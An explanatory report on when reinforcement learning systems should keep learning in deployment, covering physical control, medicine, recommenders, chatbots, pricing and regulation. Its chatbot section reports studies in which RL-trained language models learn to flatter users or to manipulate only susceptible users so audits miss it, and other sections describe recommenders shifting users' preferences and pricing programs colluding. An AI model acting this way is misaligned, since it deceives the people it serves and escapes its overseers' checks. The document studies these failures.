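Results are less reassuring when the simulator is learned from data. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, trained models on four data sets from a physics simulator of another tokamak, then trained a policy inside each model. They tested each policy in the original simulator under six conditions, for up to 400 steps (0.4 seconds) each. The policy trained in the model with the lowest prediction error (0.381) lasted only 43.2% of the test in its worst condition. A policy trained in a model with nearly twice the error (0.708) lasted at least 94.2% of the test in every condition.

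Both policies completed five of the six tests, so the pass rate alone would not have shown the difference between them. Policies trained with random disturbances added to their actions completed 5 of 24 tests, compared with 19 of 24 for the others, although such training might be expected to make a policy more robust. Shi and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination, so chance may explain some of these gaps, and they used no hardware. Even so, the ranking by prediction error was a poor guide to how the policies would fail.

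### Power grids, where the physics is well known

Lambert used the power grid as an example of a system engineers can model. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) show in *RL2Grid* that knowing the equations does not make a grid easy to control. They worked with grid operators to build a set of simulated tasks in which an agent acts every five minutes to try to keep a grid running for a month. The data were synthetic, and all the learning took place in simulation.

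On a small grid with 14 substations, a standard RL algorithm called PPO kept the power on for 74% of the month. This rose to 99% when it followed a rule borrowed from human operators, which was to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, PPO kept the power on for between 4% and 7% of the month on its own, and no more than 29% with the operators' rules. One difficulty is that a single substation in the larger grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. The training runs were limited to 48 hours, so these figures are not the best RL could achieve.

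Marchesini and colleagues also tried to make the agent safer by penalising it when lines were overloaded. On the small grid, the penalised agents overloaded the lines more severely than the ordinary ones, possibly because the extra condition made it harder to learn anything useful. Penalising an agent for causing harm encourages it to avoid harm but does not guarantee that it will.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, enforces the limit with a program separate from the learned policy. Before each action, the program simulates the next moment on the grid. If any line would exceed its capacity, the program blocks the action and substitutes a safer one. This study also used a simulated grid, and the policy did not learn after training. In normal conditions, the policy lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps without the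 check and 188 with it, and the average peak load on the lines fell from 92% to 89% of capacity.

Malik overstates the case in describing safety as guaranteed whatever the policy does. An average of 188 steps means some runs ended early, and runs of random actions screened by the check lasted only 102 steps. A program that looks one step ahead can approve actions that eventually leave no safe move. It also needs an accurate model, though only of the next moment. The simulation lemma explains why that is easier to get than a model of a whole month.

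### Cooling systems that learned in working buildings

The clearest physical example of live learning comes from air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane at a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of either cooling plant, so the system learned from the plant's records and its own actions, and the team retrained it every day.

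Every five minutes, the system evaluated 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits on its actions. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements, such as temperatures. The system discarded combinations that might push a measurement out of range, and was more cautious when the networks disagreed. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally explored other options. The building's ordinary control software could still alter unsafe commands, and took over when the system found no safe action.

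For three months at each site, the learning system and Trane's existing controller ran the plant on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and demand, the team found energy savings of 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building. The learning system kept the measurements within range about as often as the existing controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

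Luo and colleagues found that a model with low prediction error could still be useless for control. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied in the records. A network could therefore forecast energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling alone, without learning what would happen if the system changed a setting. The team caught this by using the model to predict the effect of a half-degree Fahrenheit change in a chiller's setting and comparing the result with engineers' expectations.

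Conditions also changed during the trials. Dirt builds up in chillers and sensors drift, so a model that is accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn. This is a reason both to let the system keep learning and not to rely on one past accuracy test.

These trials were reasonable because engineers knew which settings could do damage, and a mistake would usually waste energy or make a room uncomfortable. They still look doubtful on a strict reading of Lambert's criterion, because nobody could simulate the plants well. The 59 limits on actions were certain to hold, but the 24 limits on measurements depended on the model's predictions, and the system sometimes broke them, as the old controller did.

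### Sepsis treatment, learned from hospital records

Fewer experiments are safe in medicine. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski et al., 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that learned offline from about 17,000 intensive care stays and did not treat anyone. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The system sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived.

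Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors' own, and found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. This doesn't prove that the recommendations would save lives, since doctors may depart from the usual doses when a patient is already dying for reasons the records don't show.

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. The method in the video app example weights each action by the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's. It becomes much less reliable for a sequence of decisions because the weights are multiplied together. Suppose a patient receives 18 doses over three days and doctors give the recommended dose half the time, independently at each decision. Only 1 patient in 262,144 would receive the recommended dose every time,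 so 17,000 stays would probably include no such patient.

Researchers can instead build a model of how patients respond and test the new policy on it. Gazi and colleagues also describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model with weighting and give sound estimates if either part is correct. But if a doctor reacted to something nobody recorded, such as how pale a patient looked, both the model and the weights can still be wrong.

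*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) advises readers to ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients really supported the estimate, and whether the system would behave sensibly with new patients.

Later work on sepsis has paid more attention to dangerous recommendations. Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, worked with clinicians to define four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the four categories, and changing its reward made it safer still. In 2025 Kalimouttou and colleagues published *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, which used RL to learn when to start vasopressin and tested the resulting rule on records from other hospitals. This question is narrower,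 so more of the patients in the records can help answer it. But both studies relied on data from past patients and could not show that following the advice would reduce deaths.

### Phone prompts that learned during the trial

Online RL has gone further in mobile health, where the action is often just a message. Researchers have deployed HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, four times, according to Gazi and colleagues. The first deployment was with inactive adults, the next two were with adults with mildly high blood pressure, and the fourth was with adults with obesity. The first version sent suggestions at random with a fixed probability. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a walking suggestion raised step counts over the next half hour by about 24% on average. Across all types of suggestion, including prompts to break up long periods of sitting, the average rise was 14%,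 and the effect faded over the six-week study.

Later versions used an algorithm that learned, during the trial, when a suggestion was likely to help. Its designers never let the probability of sending a suggestion get close to 0 or 1, so that the algorithm kept exploring and researchers could still measure the suggestions' effect. It was harder to tell whether the learning was useful. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh et al., 2024) uses HeartSteps data to show how to test whether an algorithm has really adapted to a user or only appears to have done so by chance.

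*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella et al., 2025) describes Oralytics, which applied a similar method to toothbrushing. For 70 days, the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 participants a prompt. It pooled everyone's data to learn faster and updated its policy weekly. The designers kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80%, and prepared a schedule of messages in advance in case the system failed. The paper examines how well the algorithm learned, and leaves the question of whether Oralytics improves brushing to a later randomised trial.

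Nobody can accurately predict how a person will respond to a phone message. People are harder to simulate than computers, as Cursor's engineers found with programmers. These trials were acceptable because a badly timed message is usually just annoying, although people who get too many may stop using the app and lose its benefits.

Gazi and colleagues consider such trials promising but see a wide gap between RL research and routine use. RL has done best where an agent can practise extensively, on the real system or in an accurate simulator, and where conditions stay much the same. Neither condition holds with people. Researchers therefore often choose a model they know is too simple, because it learns more steadily from little data. But if the model is wrong, some common algorithms may never settle on a policy for an individual, however many people take part, and two identical trials could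 end with different policies.

### Limiting the worst outcome

The ability to limit the worst outcome is a better criterion than predictive accuracy for deciding when to restrict learning. Predictions would be poor for the cooling trials and the phone prompts, but their designers could keep mistakes small. Learned controllers often failed on the simulated grids, even though the underlying physics is well known. In the plasma simulations, the model that predicted best led to a policy with one of the worst failures.

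Setting a safe limit still requires some knowledge of the dynamics, since a drug dose within a hospital's cap may kill a patient whose heart is failing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also warn designers not to depend on a backup controller that steps in when the policy breaks a safety rule.

The "robust" approach that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe handles doubt about the dynamics by judging each policy on its worst result across a set of plausible models. If one policy scores 90 under the most likely model and 20 under another plausible one, while a second policy scores 80 and 70, the robust approach picks the second. This approach tends to be overly cautious, and it protects only against the possibilities included in the set.

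A regulator could therefore ask the operator to show that the worst credible result of any permitted series of actions is tolerable, even if the system learns badly. The operator could show this with an accurate model, fixed limits, an independent check or a harmless set of actions. Under this test, the cooling system could keep learning in a building that nobody can simulate, but a sepsis system could not experiment with doses on its own until doctors knew which doses were safe for which patients.

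## Do the effects stay inside the system being optimised?

The limits on the cooling system worked because nearly all the damage it could do would happen inside the plant, where sensors could detect it. A system whose environment consists of people or other learning systems can do harm that its operator never measures. Lambert's second criterion, the closedness of the abstraction, addresses this concern. He also noted on Interconnects that a designer could instead treat the app as the environment and the user as an agent acting on it for reward. The app and the user then each change in response to the other.

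Harm in these settings has three possible causes. The operator may have chosen a bad reward, the system may have learned something harmful from its live experiments, or one policy may reach so many people that small effects add up. A ban on online RL addresses only the live experiments, so it helps only if a fixed policy with the same reward and reach would have done less harm.

### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

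*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates people's opinions because this brings more engagement later. In the paper's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. One simulated user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies findings from research on how people react to opposing views on social media.

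If the recommender shows this user only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. Now suppose that seeing ten right-wing articles first raises the user's left-wing click rate to 75%. (The figure of ten is invented.) The right-wing articles then get 10 × 0.1 = 1 click and the 20 left-wing articles that follow get 20 × 0.75 = 15, for an expected total of 16.

Showing a right-wing article reduces immediate clicks by 0.3, so a system gains from it only if it plans far enough ahead. This particular plan does better than showing only left-wing articles when the discount factor is above about 0.94, which corresponds to planning about 17 decisions ahead.

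Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, an RL method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. With left-wing and right-wing users, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side until about halfway through, and articles from the user's own side after that. It showed centrist users, whose tastes it could not change, what they already liked.

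A much simpler rule earned similar rewards by trying sources at random for ten articles and then using only the most successful one. Tampering therefore added little to the recommender's reward, but training repeatedly produced it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans measured this behaviour after the policy had stopped learning. The policy still responded to each user's clicks, but by a fixed rule, and it used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training. Freezing the policy before release would therefore not have removed the harm.

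They also give a formal test for tampering. A policy exploits tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect later preferences. Researchers can simulate that world but cannot create it for real users, which makes the definition hard to use as a legal standard.

### Live training compared with training from logs

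*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test of whether live learning matters. It simulates users whose preferences are directions on a circle, and an item is more engaging the closer it lies to a user's preferred direction. Over time, users drift towards preferences that the feed makes easy to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement if it moves users' preferences there.

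Carroll and colleagues compared an RL recommender trained for engagement with a short-sighted one. Over a whole session, the RL recommender scored 7.49 per user and the short-sighted one scored 5.71. When the same choices were scored by the preferences users had at the start, the RL recommender fell to −0.08 and the short-sighted one to 1.99. The users were engaged, but with things that would not have interested them before. The researchers got similar results when they used the preferences people would have developed from random recommendations, their stand-in for a natural change of taste.

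They also trained recommenders with a reward that counted all three scores, which penalised a recommender for moving users away from the two reference points. They trained each version both directly on the simulated users, as if it were live, and inside a model fitted to logs of those users' behaviour. The table gives the sum of the three scores, where higher is better.

| Reward | Trained directly on users | Trained in a model built from logs |
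|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 6.33 | 3.36 |
| Engagement with a penalty for shifting preferences | 16.05 | 15.52 |

Training from logs gave no protection, and with the engagement reward it did worse than live training. Changing the reward made a large difference with both methods, so a ban on online RL would have been the wrong remedy, at least in this simulation.

The penalty cut engagement by about 30% with direct training and 14% with training from logs. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it large. The model built from logs also overestimated the worst policy's score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. It still ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, so a regulator might be able to use an operator's own model to judge which policy is safer, but not how much harm either would do.

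Neither paper involved real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule by which their simulated users become polarised, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results show that a long-horizon recommender can learn to change its users when they can be changed in ways that increase its reward, but not how often this happens on a real platform.

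### What YouTube measured when it used RL

YouTube has used RL to choose which of millions of videos to recommend. The policy, described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), learned from logs of what earlier versions and other recommenders had shown. It received new data within 24 hours, soon enough to count as online RL.

To explore, YouTube's system sampled from videos it already rated as likely choices, because purely random exploration would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations. When 5% of users received these exploratory recommendations, and the system learned from the results, their watch time rose by 0.07%. A later change, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, added 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were tests of one component, not of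 RL as a replacement for YouTube's whole recommender.

Small percentage changes matter at YouTube's scale. Gilbert and colleagues note that the platform had reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. A 0.07% rise across the whole platform would add 700,000 hours a day.

The reward covered the following 4 to 10 hours, long enough to favour videos that keep somebody watching all evening. It would not directly reward a change of opinion that increased viewing only after months. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences changed, but Minmin Chen, the lead author, told a conference that the system could "lead the users towards a different state", according to the New Statesman. She was contrasting this with recommending familiar content, so she may as easily have meant broadening users' tastes as manipulating them.

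*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes another YouTube test, which changed only the model's planning horizon. It replaced a short-term engagement score with an estimate of engagement over several days. The new score still measured engagement, but the same design could show whether planning ahead changes what people want if the company also surveyed users.

Public complaints about YouTube are weak evidence about RL because, as Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022, the big social platforms still relied largely on static machine learning, though Google was moving towards RL. Research on political videos also suggests that the recommender is not the only cause of partisan viewing. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) quotes Amir Ghasemian, a co-author of one study, who says that people watch more partisan videos after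 seeing some because their preferences change, not because YouTube recommends more of them. His explanation still supports the assumption behind user tampering, that showing people something can change what they want.

### What field experiments on feeds have found

Experiments on real feeds have tested ranking rules rather than RL itself, and their results are mixed. A study with Meta during the 2020 US election switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no significant effect on their political attitudes or their hostility towards the other party.

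An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect on users' political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. Neither party identification nor hostility between the parties changed.

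Users showed no comparable change when the researchers switched the algorithm off. The University of St.Gallen explains that they kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. The effects of a bad policy may therefore continue after an operator withdraws it, because users have changed their own settings in the meantime.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a narrower change without X's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

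Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American public opinion. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that come close to zero. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

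The extension used a fixed rule and did not learn from the volunteers, so a feed can change how people feel about their opponents without RL. The experiment also found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. If that holds in general, removing hostile posts would barely affect the reward of a system that learns from engagement, so training would do little to make the system remove them.

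The choice of reward may explain another finding about X, reported by Petrova (2026) in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. The research suggests that the platform favours posts its users disagree with, perhaps because they reply to argue. If a ranking system counts an angry reply as engagement, it will show more of what made the user angry. Freezing the system would not stop it from favouring those posts.

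All these experiments probably miss the exo-feedback, because they change what a few people see while everyone else keeps posting for the usual feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta study could not detect whether ranking changes what people produce. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that debates about feeds overlook this effect when they ask only whether ranking changes users' beliefs. The effect depends heavily on scale, because creators have little reason to adapt to a new ranking if only 1% of their audience sees it.

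### Chatbots that learn from users' approval

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can raise its score by being useful or by saying what people want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with RL on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive ways to get good ratings.

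Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. An audit could easily miss this. If a tester reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users, there is a 13% chance that none of them is susceptible. Testers who play the users themselves may never see the behaviour if none of them seems vulnerable.

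Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler. In these experiments, the feedback the models learned from caused the manipulation. But once a model had learned to recognise susceptible users, a copy that was no longer being trained could still exploit them.

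A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

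OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update on past feedback and released it as a fixed model, so a rule against continuous learning would not have prevented its sycophancy. This approach did leave time to inspect the model before release, and some expert testers said it seemed slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small live trial liked the new version. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The live trial had the same weakness as the reward, because both depended on what users liked.

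The mistake was more serious because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and most of them received the update at about the same time. A staged release might have limited the number affected, but only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval.

Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond one update. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on such ratings, which come from the user and not from the other person in the conflict, will tend to reward flattery however often it updates the model.

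### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

Markets pose a different problem because a pricing program's environment includes its competitors' programs. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published a simulation of two firms that sell similar products and set prices by Q-learning. Each program chose from 15 prices and could base its choice only on what both firms had charged in the previous round. The programs could not send each other messages, and no one had programmed them to cooperate.

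Each program kept a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a after the previous prices s. After every round it updated one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the last term is the program's estimate of the best long-run profit from those prices. The discount factor γ was 0.95. The programs explored by choosing prices at random, often at first and less over time.

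Calvano and his colleagues measured the outcome with a profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means ordinary competition, in which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and a Δ of 1 means the firms do as well as a single monopolist. In the main example, each firm earns a profit of about 0.22 per round under competition and about 0.34 under monopoly. The programs reached a Δ of 0.85, which is a profit of about 0.32 each. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

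High prices alone do not show collusion, since a program might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The researchers therefore waited until the programs had settled on a strategy, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response. Both prices then returned to their old level over the next several rounds, and the first cut was usually unprofitable.

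A short price war can be enough to sustain the high price by making undercutting unprofitable. Under the same demand conditions, the most profitable undercut raises a firm's profit from 0.32 to about 0.35 for one round. If the firm then earns the competitive profit of 0.22 for a single round, it loses about three times what it gained.

The programs punished the price cut after they had stopped exploring. Two firms could therefore train their programs in a simulation, freeze them, and still keep prices high. Learning in a real market would be slow, because the simulated programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds.

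In 2022, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the same year, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that prices depended on how programs learned, even when all were rewarded for profit. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged reached high prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to competitive prices.

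In another 2022 paper, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn took programs that had learned to collude with one partner and matched them with programs from other training runs. Collusion consistently broke down because each program had adapted to its original partner's habits. It survived when the researchers restricted the strategies that the programs could learn. Freezing policies could therefore help if rival firms train separately, but not if they buy similar software from the same supplier or coordinate its design.

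Collusion may not require any learning in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on existing language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. The agents could read past prices and keep notes, but nobody updated the underlying models, so a ban on online RL would not cover these agents.

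### What German petrol stations can show

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, who studied petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to rivals, and classified a station as an adopter if several of these measures shifted suddenly at about the same time.

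The 2020 working paper "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" found that adopting algorithmic pricing software raised profit margins at German petrol stations by an average of 9%, and that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The version published in 2024 also found that in markets with three stations, margins rose only when all three had adopted it.

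Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a station without rivals should have benefited from that too. Margins in the two-station markets also took about a year to start rising, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. It would fit equally well with managers gradually adjusting the settings, or with fixed rules that matched a rival's price so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile. The study's evidence is limited to inferences about which stations adopted software and how margins changed, so it cannot show whether the software used RL or kept learning after installation.

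Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown how fixed pricing rules could produce a similar result. If one seller can reprice within the hour and its rival only once a week, the slower seller knows that the faster one will match or beat any cut, so it has less reason to cut prices. Both can end up charging more than they would in ordinary competition.

Profit is the reward in all these cases, and a regulator can hardly forbid firms from seeking it. Scale, here the number of competitors using such programs, also matters. The case for treating live learning as a separate cause is stronger here than with feeds or chatbots, because it lets programs that had no previous contact adapt to each other. A regulator might reasonably require competing firms to train their programs separately and keep them fixed for some time, though this would not stop a fast price-matching rule.

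### How an operator could separate the causes

An operator could find out whether live learning does harm by varying the reward and the learning separately, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users. A video platform could again run its test in groups of countries that share few creators. In some groups, the recommender would keep learning from its own recommendations, and in others it would stay fixed for six months. Half of each group would use the ordinary engagement reward, and the other half would use one that also counted whether people later regretted what they watched.

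Suppose a trial found that with the engagement reward, users regret 10% of their viewing under live learning and 9% under a fixed policy, while a revised reward lowers both figures to about 4%. Freezing the policy would then prevent a tenth of the regretted viewing and changing the reward would prevent more than half, so a regulator should concentrate on the reward. If a similar trial of pricing programs found prices 12% above the competitive level under live learning and 2% above it with fixed programs, restricting live learning would make sense.

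The fixed policies must not learn from the live system's logs. Chen and colleagues found that each version of YouTube's recommender supplied the training data for the next, so a fixed policy trained on such logs could inherit whatever the live system had learned by experimenting. Few groups of countries are similar enough to compare, and the results would have wide margins of error.

Outsiders could carry out only part of this trial. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, but they could not change how X trains its models. Only the platform can compare live learning with a fixed policy, unless a law gives someone else the access to do so.

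## Does existing regulation reach systems that keep learning?

On Interconnects, Lambert described existing rules as scaffolding for RL. If that is what his third criterion means, a hospital is a better place for a learning system than a news feed.

A long rulebook can also reasonably be read the opposite way, as a sign that a domain is dangerous, because legislatures tend to write strict rules after people have died or lost their savings. Lambert came close to this view when he thought transport would suit RL better than medicine, partly because medicine has more formal rules and norms to work around. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* does not settle whether heavy or light regulation counts against online RL.

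One reading measures how dangerous an activity is without rules, and the other measures how much danger remains once the rules apply. Suppose an insulin controller would cause 50 serious injuries a year without rules, and testing requirements prevent 48 of them. A warehouse robot causes 5 a year with no rules at all. The controller is much more dangerous without rules, but with them it causes only 2 injuries a year, fewer than the robot. Now suppose that half of the controller's 50 injuries would come from changes it learns after it goes on sale, and that the rules apply only to the version the company first submitted. The rules then prevent 24 injuries and leave 26. These figures are invented, but in real domains Lambert's reading also depends on the rules applying to what the system learns.

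### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A device that updated itself every week could need 52 applications a year. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically, and calls the automatic kind "continuous learning".

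Before any update, the manufacturer submits a plan with three parts. The description lists the intended changes and the performance they should produce. The protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model and test the result, and it sets the pass mark in advance. The impact assessment covers benefits and risks. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different sites than the training data. Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023) reports that the draft guidance recommended a limited number of specific, testable changes, each marked as automatic or manual. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025 and kept the three-part structure.

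The manufacturer follows the protocol for each update and, if the update passes, can release it without asking the FDA again. It must then record the change and update the device's labelling, according to the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). A change outside the plan, or a departure from the protocol, needs a new application. The FDA may also require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

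A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires the company to compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise each self-modified device could slightly lower the standard for the next.

This regulatory system suits narrow learning, such as adjusting an alarm threshold to a hospital's patients. A policy that explores new treatments might learn something the plan does not list, and the manufacturer could not release that change under the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the underlying statute is. A company that cannot describe what its device may learn would have little to put in a plan.

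### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring and education, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

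*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, however, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

This resembles the FDA's plan, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system without an outside check. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that providers can also choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A company that described its future updates as "retraining on recent applications to improve accuracy" could try to include almost any learned change. Schnurr wants regulators to publish examples of changes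 that do and do not count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes his paper, though this proposal would make the exemption harder to apply too broadly.

Article 15(4) applies while the system learns. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Suppose a hiring system learns from managers' ratings of the people it recommended. If it starts by underrating older applicants, few of them get jobs, so it collects little evidence that it was wrong. The provider would have to look for this loop and counteract it, for instance by sending some applicants to a human recruiter whatever their score. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much feedback is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial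 Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules.

After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Monitoring one system can miss what its updates do to another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarms on the ward. An update to the first program, within its approved plan, makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the unchanged alarms were tested with the old scores, so they may now miss patients who are getting worse. A conformity assessment of each product alone does not address this kind of exo-feedback.

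None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Medical devices have the later date, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not settle whether learning alone counts as a design change. If it does not, a company could release a hiring system in November 2027 and let it learn for years without an assessment.

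### Trading algorithms and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash partly to a fund selling 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's sale mattered.

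The program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, but the crash shows how a trading program can respond to activity that its own sales helped cause. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then steadied and began to recover. In the stock market, some shares went on to trade for a cent and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

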